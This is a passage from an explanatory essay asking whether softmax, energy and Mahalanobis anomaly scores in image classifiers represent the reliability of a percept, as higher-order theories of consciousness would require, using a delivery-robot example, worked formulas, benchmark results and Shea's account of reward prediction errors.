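# Does an anomaly score represent the reliability of a percept? Softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores as candidate metarepresentations

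## What is being asked, and why does it matter to theories of consciousness?

An anomaly score is a single number that software computes from the internal activity of a neural network. Engineers use it to flag inputs that the network may handle badly. Such scores matter to philosophers of mind because higher-order theories of consciousness hold that a perceptual state is conscious only if the system that has it also represents that state. An anomaly score may be a simple example of a machine representing its own perception, depending on what the score represents, if anything.

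Suppose a delivery robot's camera feeds an image classifier, a network that labels whatever is ahead on the pavement as a dog, a child or a bin. The robot meets a dog wearing a hooded raincoat and four small boots, and the classifier outputs "child". A second program, the detector, reads the classifier's internal activity and outputs an anomaly score well above those that ordinary dogs, children and bins produce. The score might mean that the classification is unreliable, or that something in the street is odd. It might also mean nothing to the robot, like the temperature of its processor.

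Detectors of this kind fall into a few standard families. Some, including the softmax and energy scores, use the logits, which are the raw numbers the classifier gives each class before converting them into probabilities. Others, such as the Mahalanobis score, use the feature vector, which is the list of activations in a late layer, and measure how far it lies from the feature vectors of the training images. *CORE* (2026), which proposes a newer detector, still groups much of the field this way.

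### What it takes to represent something

Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, defines representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for other things, often things outside it. What a representation stands for is its content. When the robot's classifier outputs "child", it is in an internal state whose content, put into English, is that there is a child ahead. The content fixes a correctness condition, which is what must be true for the representation to be correct. In this case there must be a child ahead, but there is a dog, so the robot misrepresents the street.

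Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, requires any theory of content to account for the possibility of error, because people cite contents to explain behaviour, and a false content explains why behaviour goes wrong. For example, someone misses the train because they think it is not yet eight o'clock. If the robot stops and plays a dog its recorded message for children, the false content explains that mistake too.

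The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that carries the content, in this case a pattern of activations. It needn't have the properties it represents. A pattern of activations can represent a person's height, for example, without having a height itself. Martínez notes that one can call something a vehicle without taking a stand on which content it carries, or on whether it carries any. We can treat the anomaly score this way, as a number in the robot's memory that is a candidate vehicle and whose content is in dispute.

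A first-order representation, such as "child", is about the world outside the system. A metarepresentation, or higher-order representation, is about another representation. Here, the robot's "percept" is its current perceptual representation, and the term doesn't imply that the robot experiences anything. A state that represented the current percept as probably wrong would be a metarepresentation, and its correctness would depend on facts about the percept.

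A state's origin is a poor guide to whether it is a metarepresentation. In *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, Sebastián and Artiga distinguish representations that are about other representations from those that are merely caused by them. In the visual system, for example, a state for red and another for motion together produce a state that represents a red moving object, not the two states that produced it. Similarly, the robot's classifier computes "child" from a feature vector, but no one thinks "child" describes that vector. So the detector's score could be computed from the classifier's activity and still be a first-order representation.

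*Apes have culture but may not know that they do* distinguishes a weaker sense of "metarepresentation", representing a representation, from a stronger one, representing it *as* a representation. A robot could meet the weaker sense by logging that a certain activation pattern occurred at noon, without registering that the pattern can be right or wrong about the street. Representing a percept as unreliable seems to require the stronger sense, because only something that can be wrong is unreliable in the relevant way.

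### The higher-order claim

Higher-order theories start from the idea that mental states can be conscious or unconscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives the usual examples. A driver "comes to" after miles on automatic pilot, unaware of much of the route, but must have been seeing the road. People with blindsight, who have lost part of their primary visual cortex, report seeing nothing in a region of the visual field but can guess with remarkable accuracy what is there. According to higher-order theories, conscious seeing adds the subject's awareness of being in the state, and this awareness consists in representing the state. *The Misunderstood Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, by Brown, Lau and LeDoux, divides the position into two commitments. The first is that a first-order representation is never enough for conscious experience.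 The second is that an organism that is in no way aware of itself as being in a state is not in a phenomenally conscious state, meaning a state there is something it is like to be in.

First-order theorists such as Fred Dretske and Michael Tye hold instead that a percept is conscious when its fine-grained content is available to guide thought and action, without any second representation. If they are right, it hardly matters to the robot's consciousness whether the anomaly score is a metarepresentation. Higher-order theorists have reason to care a good deal, because on their view the classification "child" is unconscious without a higher-order representation of it, however good the classifier becomes.

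Perceptual reality monitoring (PRM), a higher-order theory developed by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, comes close to describing an anomaly detector. It starts from the fact that neurons fire for many reasons besides the presence of what they represent, such as random noise, a memory held in mind or an expectation. Michel, in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, describes the mechanism that PRM posits to deal with this, a "discriminator" that judges whether a sensory signal reliably reflects the world as it is now. If it judges the signal reliable, it passes on to the belief system a representation that refers to the signal and marks it as reliable, and the percept is conscious. The name comes from generative adversarial networks, a machine-learning method in which two networks are trained against each other. A generator makes samples, such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator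 receives real and generated samples and outputs the probability that each is real. *Beyond the reducing valve* compares the pair to a forger and a connoisseur. Training improves the generator at making samples that pass and the discriminator at catching them, and if the generator becomes perfect, the discriminator can do no better than chance. Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, applied the scheme to the brain, with the visual system as generator, and suggested that the discriminator can count as a higher-order representation of lower-level percepts, while calling the psychological part of the paper "rampantly speculative".

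Like this discriminator, the robot's detector takes the internal state of a perceptual system as input and outputs a verdict, but the two differ in how they are trained and what they detect. The discriminator in an adversarial network learns from examples of both real and fake. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that anomaly detectors mostly get no examples of what they should catch, and that engineers fit them to the classifier's own training data. PRM's discriminator mainly distinguishes signals with an outside cause from signals that the brain generated itself. The robot's percept of the costumed dog is false, but it is not a hallucination, because light from a real animal caused it. For the robot, then, "unreliable" has to mean something like "likely to be wrong about what is ahead", which covers more than "internally generated".

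### Two readings of the score

The high score could mean that the percept is unreliable, which would make it a metarepresentation, about the robot's own "child" state. Or it could mean only that the scene is unusual compared with the training data, which would make it a first-order representation, one more description of the street alongside "dog", "child" and "bin". In the case of the costumed dog, the scene is unusual and the percept is wrong. The score is therefore correct on either reading, and the case can't show which one is right.

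Other cases pull the readings apart, and Guérin and colleagues supply definitions that show where. Write *f*(*x*) for the class that a network gives to an input *x*, and Ω(*x*) for the true class. The network's scope is the set of inputs for which *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*). A perfect error monitor outputs 1 for every input outside the scope and 0 for every input inside it. A perfect out-of-distribution detector outputs 1 for every input from outside the distribution that produced the training data, and 0 otherwise. The network *f* does not appear in that second definition. Suppose the robot's owner installs a better classifier that has learned from the same images. The scope changes, and a verdict that was true of the old percept may be false of the new one. The dog in the raincoat is exactly as unusual as before. (An unreliable percept can happen to be right, so "outside the scope" is a slightly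 crude stand-in for "unreliable", but it is one that engineers can check.)

A network can classify an unusual image correctly and an ordinary one incorrectly. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of a standard dataset by a factor of two, a network's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%, so it still labelled most of the altered images correctly. To measure how much errors on ordinary images matter, they simulated a flawless out-of-distribution detector, using their knowledge of which dataset each image came from, and ran it on 54 combinations of datasets and networks. In 18 of these, the unusual images showed things for which the network had no class, and the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It did worse when the unusual images were altered versions of familiar classes, such as blurred or brightened ones. The costumed dog belongs with these,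 because "dog" is on the robot's list and the classifier could have got it right. Since no real detector is flawless, the experiment doesn't show what any real score means, but it does show that the two contents are different and that the difference matters in practice.

Real scores may not fit either reading neatly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that scores from logits measure how uncertain the model is about which of its labels to assign, and that scores from features measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier that has learned only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog happens to share the features that distinguish trucks from cars. Li and colleagues also trained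 a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so it never needed to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats. When they tested it on dogs, the probability that a Mahalanobis score ranked a random dog as more anomalous than a random familiar image was 0.537, where guessing would give 0.5.

So the raincoat raises the robot's score only if it shows up in features that the classifier has learned. The score evidently depends on how the scene affects this particular network, but this gives only weak support to the reliability reading, because the label "child" depends on the network in the same way and is still about the street.

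### Information, representation and consciousness

Whether the score carries information about reliability is a statistical question. It does if errors are more likely when the score is high, just as a fire is more likely when smoke is coming from a window. An engineer can test this by sending the robot past a few thousand dogs, children and bins and checking whether it makes more mistakes when the score is high.

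Even if the score carries information about reliability, that would not show that it represents reliability, because it carries information about many other things too. A high score may also make it more probable that someone is in costume, that there is rain on the lens, that it is Halloween, or that the activations from which the detector computed the score have certain properties. Shea makes the general point that a representation correlates with very many conditions at once, so correlation alone cannot determine which of them is its content. Choosing the strongest correlation doesn't solve the problem, since that is usually with a nearby internal state. Sebastián and Artiga identify a particular difficulty for metarepresentation. A state about red things and a state about one's own seeing of red can correlate about equally well with the same conditions, so a theory based only on probabilities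 cannot distinguish them.

Martínez discusses tree rings, which carry excellent information about a tree's age but arguably aren't representations at all. A forester can read the rings, but nothing in the tree does, so they represent nothing to the tree. An anomaly score written to a log file for an engineer to read next week could likewise represent nothing to the system that produced it.

Consciousness is a further question, as higher-order theorists themselves stress. Brown and colleagues say it is a common misunderstanding of their view that it equates consciousness with metacognition or confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the awareness must also normally come without inference. Someone who infers from a session with a psychiatrist that they want to kill their boss represents that desire, but it may still not feel like a conscious one. Michel imagines a robot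 with a PRM discriminator and much else that the delivery robot lacks, including a general system for forming beliefs and a stubborn disposition to believe whatever the discriminator endorses. Michel says only that this robot is as good a guess as any at what a conscious machine would look like.

The remaining question is whether the score has the content "this percept is unreliable", which would make it false when the percept is in fact reliable. Suppose the classifier handles snow very well, although its training images contained hardly any. The robot meets a dog covered in thick snow, the classifier correctly outputs "dog", and the anomaly score is high. The detector has made a mistake if the score represents reliability, but not if it represents unusualness. More data on how scores correlate with errors will not settle which description is right. Higher-order theories do not settle it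 either, although applying them to the robot requires an answer. If the score is only about the scene, it gives the robot no metarepresentation, so according to these theories it does nothing to make the robot's percepts conscious, however well it predicts the robot's errors.

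## What do softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores compute?

All three scores start from numbers that the classifier has to compute anyway in order to label an image. The robot's camera supplies a grid of pixel values. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, using weights that training has fixed. One of the last of these lists is the feature vector, *h*, which in common image classifiers has roughly 500 to 2,000 entries. The final layer then computes a logit for each class *k*:

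*z*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is a list of weights as long as *h*, and *b*ₖ is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Training sets both *w*ₖ and *b*ₖ. The robot has three classes, so the network produces three logits, and the label is the class with the largest logit.

### Maximum softmax probability

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

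*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The sum Σⱼ runs over all the classes, so the results are positive and add up to 1. The maximum softmax probability is the largest *p*ₖ. Suppose an ordinary child on the pavement produces logits of 6 for "child", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "bin". Their exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing the first by their total gives a maximum softmax probability of about 0.976. A low maximum is a sign of an abnormal input, so an engineer who wants a score that rises with abnormality subtracts the maximum from 1.

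Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the maximum softmax probability to detect both a network's mistakes and images unlike its training data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a random correctly classified image had a higher maximum than a random misclassified one 93% of the time. The figure was 95% against photographs of scenes from another dataset.

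They also warned against reading the maximum probability as the chance that the network is correct. It averaged 80% on the CIFAR-10 images that their network misclassified, and 91% on random noise given to a network trained on handwritten digits. They attributed this to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. With two classes, a logit difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 73%, and a difference of 4 gives it 98%.

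People ordinarily read a softmax probability as a probability about the world. On this reading, 0.976 for "child" is the probability that there is a child ahead, given the image and given that whatever is ahead is a dog, a child or a bin. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so none is left for anything else, such as a scooter. The 0.976 can also be read as the probability that the label "child" is correct, since the label is correct exactly when a child is ahead.

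### Energy

Suppose the dog in the raincoat produces logits of 2 for "child", −2 for "dog" and −3 for "bin", each 4 lower than for the real child. Subtracting 4 from every logit divides every exponential by the same number, which cancels when softmax divides by the total. The maximum softmax probability is therefore 0.976 again, so a softmax score cannot separate the two images.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed replacing it with a score that keeps the total:

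*E* = −*T* log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The logarithm is natural, and *T* is a positive constant called the temperature, which is 1 from here on. For the child, the exponentials add up to about 413.5, whose logarithm is 6.02, so the energy is −6.02. For the dog, they add up to about 7.57, so the energy is −2.02. An input with higher energy counts as more unusual. Liu and colleagues give a similar pair of real images, one from CIFAR-10 and one from a different dataset. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave them maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

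A short derivation connects the two scores. Write *m* for the largest logit. The maximum softmax probability is exp(*m*) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, and taking logarithms gives

log *p*ₘₐₓ = *m* − log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ) = *m* + *E*

The sum *m* + *E* is 6 − 6.02 for the child and 2 − 2.02 for the dog. Both are about −0.02, the logarithm of 0.976. According to Liu and colleagues, familiar images tend to have a high *m* and a low *E*, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images.

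The number of classes limits how far energy can be from minus the largest logit. The sum of exponentials is at least exp(*m*) and at most the number of classes times exp(*m*), so *E* lies within 1.10 of −*m* with three classes and within 6.91 with a thousand. The scores also differ in how they treat the other logits. When these are high, an image looks more unusual by the softmax score and less unusual by energy, while a score that uses *m* alone doesn't depend on them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that softmax worked best on one network, energy on a second and the largest logit on a third.

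Familiar images tend to have low energy because each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. On images like those in the training set, the largest logit therefore grows and the energy falls. Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that energy is "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs", which would mean that images with higher energy are rarer. The idea goes back to *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), which treats exp(−*E*) as proportional to the probability density of the image.

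Interpreting energy as a measure of input density requires an assumption that ordinary training does not guarantee. The training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities. Adding 100 to every logit for some images but not others would therefore change those images' energies without changing the loss or the predicted labels. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* calls this an extra degree of freedom and uses it to define a density. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) states as a theorem that the energy of a classifier trained only to classify need not reflect the density of its inputs.

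Liu and colleagues also fine-tune the classifier on ordinary images and a large, varied collection of other images, lowering energy on the first and raising it on the second. They compare detectors by setting a threshold that passes 95% of familiar images and counting how many unusual images also pass. On CIFAR-10, 51% passed with the softmax score, 33% with energy and 3% with fine-tuned energy. But *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that, at the optimum, fine-tuned energy is a linear function of the probability that an image came from the training set rather than from the other collection. Fine-tuned energy then distinguishes between two sources, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, and no longer estimates how common an image is.

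### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went back a step, from the logits to the feature vector. Their method begins after training is over. An engineer runs the training images through the finished network, records *h* for each, and averages the vectors class by class to get a mean μₖ for each class *k*. The engineer also computes a covariance matrix *S*, which records how much each feature varies around its class mean and how the features vary together. All classes share the one matrix. The score for a new image is

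*D* = minₖ (*h* − μₖ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*h* − μₖ)

The difference *h* − μₖ is the step from the class mean to the new image. The superscript ᵀ turns that column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number. Multiplying by *S*⁻¹, the inverse of *S*, divides by the variance in each direction. The minimum selects the nearest class. The result is a squared distance, although papers often omit the word "squared", and many put a minus sign in front so that familiar images score higher.

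Suppose a network has only two features, and one class has a mean of (0, 0), a variance of 4 on the first feature and 1 on the second, and no correlation between them. The vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both four units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4² / 4 = 4 and 4² / 1 = 16. They differ because the class varies more along the first feature, where four units is two standard deviations, than along the second, where it is four. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Mahalanobis distance separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than ordinary distance did.

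Their justification relies on a fact about Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distributions. If the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, and all the clouds have the same covariance, then the probability of each class given *h* has exactly the softmax form. The squared terms in *h* are the same for every class and cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Lee and colleagues concluded that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" such a distribution. They could not be certain, because other feature distributions can also produce the softmax form. Even where the assumption holds, the distance to the nearest class is not quite a density, because a density would add up the contributions of all the classes. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) proves this for equally common classes.

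Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, checked the assumption on modern networks and found that it often fails badly. In SwinV2-B, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more, both within and between classes, than Gaussian clouds would allow. Images with long feature vectors got high anomaly scores whether they were familiar or not, and images with short ones tended to pass as familiar. Earlier Mahalanobis detectors often passed a plain black square for this reason, since a blank image produces weak activations and therefore a short feature vector.

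Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing anything else. On a SwinV2 network, this cut the number of failed tests with synthetic noise and blank images from 10 out of 17 to none.

### What each score depends on

The softmax score depends on the margins between the logits, and energy depends mostly on how large the logits are overall. Li and colleagues describe both as measures of uncertainty about the label. This fits softmax better than energy, because the classifier in the example gives the child and the dog identical probabilities for its three labels, but their energies differ by 4.

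The Mahalanobis score depends on how far the feature vector *h* lies from stored averages, and it can change even when no logit does. Suppose the robot's network has 1,000 features. Each of its three logits depends only on *h*'s position along one direction in feature space, so *h* can move in at least 997 independent directions without changing any logit. If the raincoat shifts *h* along one of these, the softmax and energy scores don't change, but the Mahalanobis score can rise.

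Conversely, an image can be as ambiguous as possible between two labels without having an unusual Mahalanobis distance. With 1,000 features, the squared distance of a training image from its own class mean averages 1,000 because of how the covariance is defined. Suppose the means for "dog" and "child" are ten standard deviations apart, and an image lies halfway between them but is typical in every other direction. If the Gaussian assumption holds and the two classes are equally common, softmax gives "dog" and "child" the same probability, so neither can exceed one half. But the squared Mahalanobis distance rises only from about 1,000 to about 1,024, which is well within the scatter of ordinary images. This example doesn't show whether any of these scores tracks the network's errors rather than novelty.

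The scores also differ in what they add to the trained network. The softmax and energy scores apply fixed formulas to the network's logits and require no further learning, although one can fine-tune the network, as Liu and colleagues did. The Mahalanobis score needs stored statistics. For a network with 1,000 classes and 1,024 features, these are about a million numbers for the class means and another million for the covariance matrix. Computing them takes one pass through the training images and doesn't change the classifier.

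### Setting the threshold

Whether a raw score is high or low depends on the network. An energy of −6.02 was ordinary for the robot's imaginary network, but it is higher than the −7.11 that Liu and colleagues' network gave to an out-of-distribution image. To classify an image by its score, an engineer picks a threshold, nearly always using familiar images alone.

Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, for example, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) scored 48,365 familiar images and set the threshold to reject the most abnormal 5%. The robot's owner could do the same by collecting 1,000 ordinary street scenes, sorting their scores from least to most abnormal, and setting the threshold just above the 950th. One ordinary scene in twenty will then set off the detector. These false alarms may be spread unevenly across classes. When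 Müller and Hein applied the 95% rule to SwinV2-B, which has 1,000 classes, the familiar images that the original Mahalanobis score rejected all came from 634 of those classes.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching guarantees to predictions, makes the procedure more exact. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses it in a safety system for robots. Given *N* calibration scores sorted from smallest to largest and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(*N* + 1), rounded up. With 1,000 scenes and a rate of 5%, that is the 951st score. A new ordinary scene then has at least a 95% probability of scoring at or below the threshold.

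This is an average over all the calibration sets the owner might have collected, and an unlucky set can give a higher false-alarm rate. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) therefore sets a more conservative threshold, which keeps the rate within the target for all but a chosen small fraction of sets.

Neither guarantee holds once conditions change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the conformal kind "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free", meaning that it holds for any kind of scene, provided new scenes come from the same source as the calibration scenes. An owner who calibrated the robot in July can't rely on the guarantee in December. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the detector misses unusual scenes, because the threshold was set using only ordinary ones.

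### How well the scores work now

Most recent comparisons use ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and test whether a score separates its images from those in other collections. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five such collections. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared detectors on 11 ImageNet classifiers and on six network designs trained on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10.

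Rozumnyi and colleagues built a much harder test from labelling errors in ImageNet. They found 655 images in its validation set that show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb that the original annotators had labelled "electric ray". They ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers. In the table, "missed" is the percentage of unusual images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, so lower is better. "Ranked correctly" is the percentage of random pairs of one unusual and one familiar image in which the unusual image gets the more abnormal score. Guessing would give 50%.

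| Test | Measure | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 ImageNet classifiers (Müller and Hein) | Missed | 52.7 | 53.0 | 42.5 | 34.9 |
| 11 ImageNet classifiers (Lee and Kang) | Ranked correctly | 82.0 | 75.8 | – | 87.3 |
| 6 CIFAR-100 designs (Lee and Kang) | Ranked correctly | 76.0 | 77.5 | – | 79.3 |
| 8 classifiers on mislabelled ImageNet images (Rozumnyi and colleagues) | Missed | 78.4 | 73.3 | 78.7 | 72.1 |

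Mahalanobis++ has the best average in every row, although on the hardest test its lead over energy is about one point. The original Mahalanobis score is less dependable. In *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026), it ranked 66.9% of pairs correctly on CIFAR-100, compared with 78.7% for softmax and 80.3% for energy.

Energy has not kept the general advantage over softmax that Liu and colleagues reported in 2020, and its performance varies widely from network to network. Across Lee and Kang's 11 ImageNet classifiers, it ranked from 52.5% to 90.4% of pairs correctly. On one of Müller and Hein's vision transformers, energy missed 30.7% of unusual images and softmax 44.6%. On a ResNet-50, an older kind of network, softmax missed 72.0% and energy 95.9%, slightly more than the 95% that flagging one image in twenty at random would have missed. Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, also found that energy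 beat softmax on two networks and did clearly worse on a third. Training might cause this variation by not tightly constraining the overall level of the logits, but none of these comparisons tests that explanation.

Detection depends more on how unusual the images are than on which score an engineer picks. With the most accurate of Rozumnyi and colleagues' classifiers, Mahalanobis++ missed 16.9% of the images in NINCO, a recent collection, and 65.0% of those that came from within ImageNet. Every pairing of a supervised classifier with a detector missed at least 64.4% of this second group. Models that match images to words did better when the researchers gave them names of similar things outside the 1,000 classes, but the best still missed 51.2%. Given the correct names, which no deployed system would have, the same model missed 6%. Its features therefore carried enough information to distinguish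 most of these images from the 1,000 classes, at least when it had the right names to compare them to.

Some published figures are much better than any in the table, but Lee and Kang show why many of them won't hold in deployment. Researchers often fit part of a detector using examples of unusual images, then test it on other images from the same collection. Lee and Kang fitted one simple detector to ImageNet features in this way, and it missed 5% of unusual images. It missed 35% when the test images came from a collection not used in fitting, because it had largely learned to recognise the original collection. Tuning a single constant on a designated validation set didn't inflate results in this way, but almost every more elaborate kind of fitting did.

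They class the original Mahalanobis detector as a method fitted on unusual images, because Lee and colleagues used such images to fit the weights that combine scores from several layers. In one test, combining the scores and slightly adjusting the input raised the proportion of unusual images caught from 55% to 96%. But Lee and colleagues also report that the method keeps its performance when they tune it on training images alone.

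If Mahalanobis++ performed at its ImageNet average, a robot using it with the usual threshold would catch six or seven out of 10 unusual scenes and raise about 50 false alarms over 1,000 ordinary ones.

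## When is a one-number signal about another representation?

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age without representing it to the tree, so a theory of content has to explain what a representation needs besides information.

One option is to rely only on statistics but choose the correlation more carefully. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, examine Marius Usher's theory, on which a state *R* represents *S* if *R* is more probable given *S* than given anything else, and *S* is more probable given *R* than given any other representation. They imagine a state that is supposed to be about one's own seeing of red, but that a second stimulus can also trigger. If that stimulus happens to accompany red things in the local environment, the state may correlate better with red things than with the seeing of red. On Usher's theory, it would then represent red things.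 Combined with a higher-order theory of consciousness, this would mean that the organism has no experience of red because of a coincidence in its surroundings.

Chris Eliasmith tried to prevent nearby internal states from counting as what a signal represents by excluding anything that the system's own computations connect to the signal. In the delivery robot, this would exclude the percept "child", because the detector computes its score from the classifier's activity, so the score would be first-order by definition. Sebastián and Artiga object that a definition of representation shouldn't decide in advance whether a signal is first-order, and they suggest looking at what a state is for.

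### Adding a consumer

The sender-receiver account, which descends from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, treats a representation as an intermediary between a sender that produces it and a receiver, or consumer, that acts on it (Pain and Mann, 2024, *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*). The sender and receiver must cooperate, meaning that some process of selection has shaped both towards a shared outcome. That process can be evolution, learning from rewards or deliberate design.

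Suppose the robot's wheel controller has the job of preventing collisions but can't detect obstacles. A range finder on the front detects them and sends the controller a voltage. The controller brakes when the voltage is high, and the engineers keep this design because robots with it hit fewer things. Pain and Mann argue that only a relation between the signal and some state of the world can fully explain such an improvement. Here that state is the presence of an obstacle close ahead, so a high voltage is correct if there is one.

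This picks out one condition from the many that correlate with the signal. High voltages are also more common on Saturdays, when the pavement is crowded. Saturdays could help explain why braking works, but only if we add that they bring obstacles. Shea, replying to reviewers, uses this as a test. The content is the condition that explains, without such an intermediate step, why the behaviour became established. Activity in the range finder's circuits correlates with the voltage better than obstacles do, but it fails the test too, because it helps to prevent collisions only when it coincides with an obstacle. The account also allows for error. If low sun dazzles the range finder and the voltage rises on an empty pavement, the signal is false, even though the sun affected the circuits just as physics predicts.

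Some signals are useful because of several conditions. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, therefore define a graded "functional content", which measures how far each state of the world helps stabilise the use of a signal. Shea, in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, gives the example of a signal with the values ⅔, ⅓ and 0 for three conditions. The signal is largely correct if the first condition holds, somewhat correct if the second does, and wholly incorrect if the third does.

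A signal can also have both descriptive content, which represents how things are, and directive content, which specifies what the consumer should do. The range finder's high voltage represents that an obstacle is close ahead and directs the controller to brake. The description is correct if there is an obstacle close ahead, and the directive is satisfied if the controller brakes. Signals in simple systems have both kinds of content, but in more complex systems a state can describe the world without prompting any particular action, or prompt an action whatever the circumstances.

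### When the relevant condition involves a content

The condition that explains a consumer's success has to lie outside the consumer, but it can lie inside the same robot or animal, and it could involve another representation. In *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational*, Shea (2012) argues that a well-studied brain signal, the reward prediction error, is an example.

For Shea, a state is a metarepresentation if its correctness condition or satisfaction condition concerns the content of another representation. A blog post that shares the title of his paper, *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), quotes his explanation that the state must do more than concern another representation: "A representational property must figure in M's correctness condition or satisfaction condition," where M is the candidate metarepresentation. The post gives the example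 of a price tag. Saying that the price is lower than last week's is metarepresenting because it describes what the tag represents, whereas saying that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer describes only its form.

If the robot has a state that is correct when certain units in its classifier are highly active, that state concerns only the vehicle of the percept "child". It would be just as correct if the same activity meant "bin" or meant nothing, so it does not meet the criterion. A state that is correct when the percept is "child" but there is no child ahead does meet it, because its correctness depends on what the percept represents.

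Proust (2019) also defines a metarepresentation as being about the meaning of a first-order representation, but holds that reflecting on one's own mental processes requires concepts of mental states and of knowledge. Shea's criterion applies to non-conceptual representations, which need correctness or satisfaction conditions but no concepts, so a rat or a detector could in principle meet it without a concept of representation. Shea offers the criterion only as a sufficient condition, so a signal that fails it might still count as a metarepresentation on some other ground.

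### The reward prediction error

The signal Shea has in mind comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from these neurons in monkeys that had learned that a cue, such as a light or a sound, came about a second before a squirt of juice. When juice arrived without the cue, the neurons fired in a burst. When the cue came first, they fired at the cue and didn't respond to the juice that followed. When the cue came but no juice followed, their firing dropped below its usual level at the moment the juice was due.

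A signal for reward itself would have responded to the expected juice. The recordings fit a reward prediction error instead, which *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* defines as the reward received minus the reward predicted. Computer scientists had already used this quantity in learning algorithms before anyone found it in a brain. In its simplest form, with *V* for the expected reward, *r* for the reward received and δ for the error, the algorithm is

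δ = *r* − *V*

new *V* = *V* + αδ

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much one outcome changes the expectation. Suppose a rat expects 4 units of food from pressing a lever and gets 6. The error is +2, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the new expectation is 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.2. If the lever keeps delivering 6 units, each error is a tenth smaller than the last, and after 20 presses the expectation is about 5.76.

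(It is an idealisation to treat the dopamine signal as one number that all the neurons broadcast. In complex environments, individual neurons respond to different features of the situation, although they behave more alike when a reward arrives.)

The expectation is the easier of the two states to interpret. A decision process consumes it when choosing between actions by their expected payoffs, and an expectation of 4 is correct if pressing the lever yields 4 units on average. The process that updates the expectation consumes the error. Its function is to bring the expectation into line with what the lever delivers, and it can't do this from the reward alone, because a reward of 6 should raise the expectation if the rat expected 4 and lower it if the rat expected 8. Adding a tenth of the error works because the error corresponds to the difference between the reward that the expectation represents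 and the reward that came. The error's correctness condition therefore includes what the expectation represents, so the error meets Shea's criterion.

Shea gives the error both descriptive and directive content. The descriptive content is that the agent's representation of the average reward for an action differs from the current feedback by a certain amount. The directive content is to revise that representation up or down in proportion to the difference. In the example, the descriptive content is that the expectation was too low by 2, and the directive content is to raise it.

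"Too low" has to mean too low for this press of the lever. Suppose the lever delivers 2 units half the time and 6 units the other half. An expectation of 4 is then right as an average, but every press starting from it produces an error of +2 or −2. If the error meant that the estimate of the average was wrong, it would always be false, but on Shea's wording it is always true, because the reward did differ from 4 by 2. These errors do little harm because the learning rate is small, so one press moves the expectation by only 0.2, and the increases and decreases largely cancel out. A reward error is therefore about how far one reward differed from the expectation, whereas calling the robot's percept unreliable is a claim about how likely the percept is to be wrong.

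### Could the error be about rewards alone?

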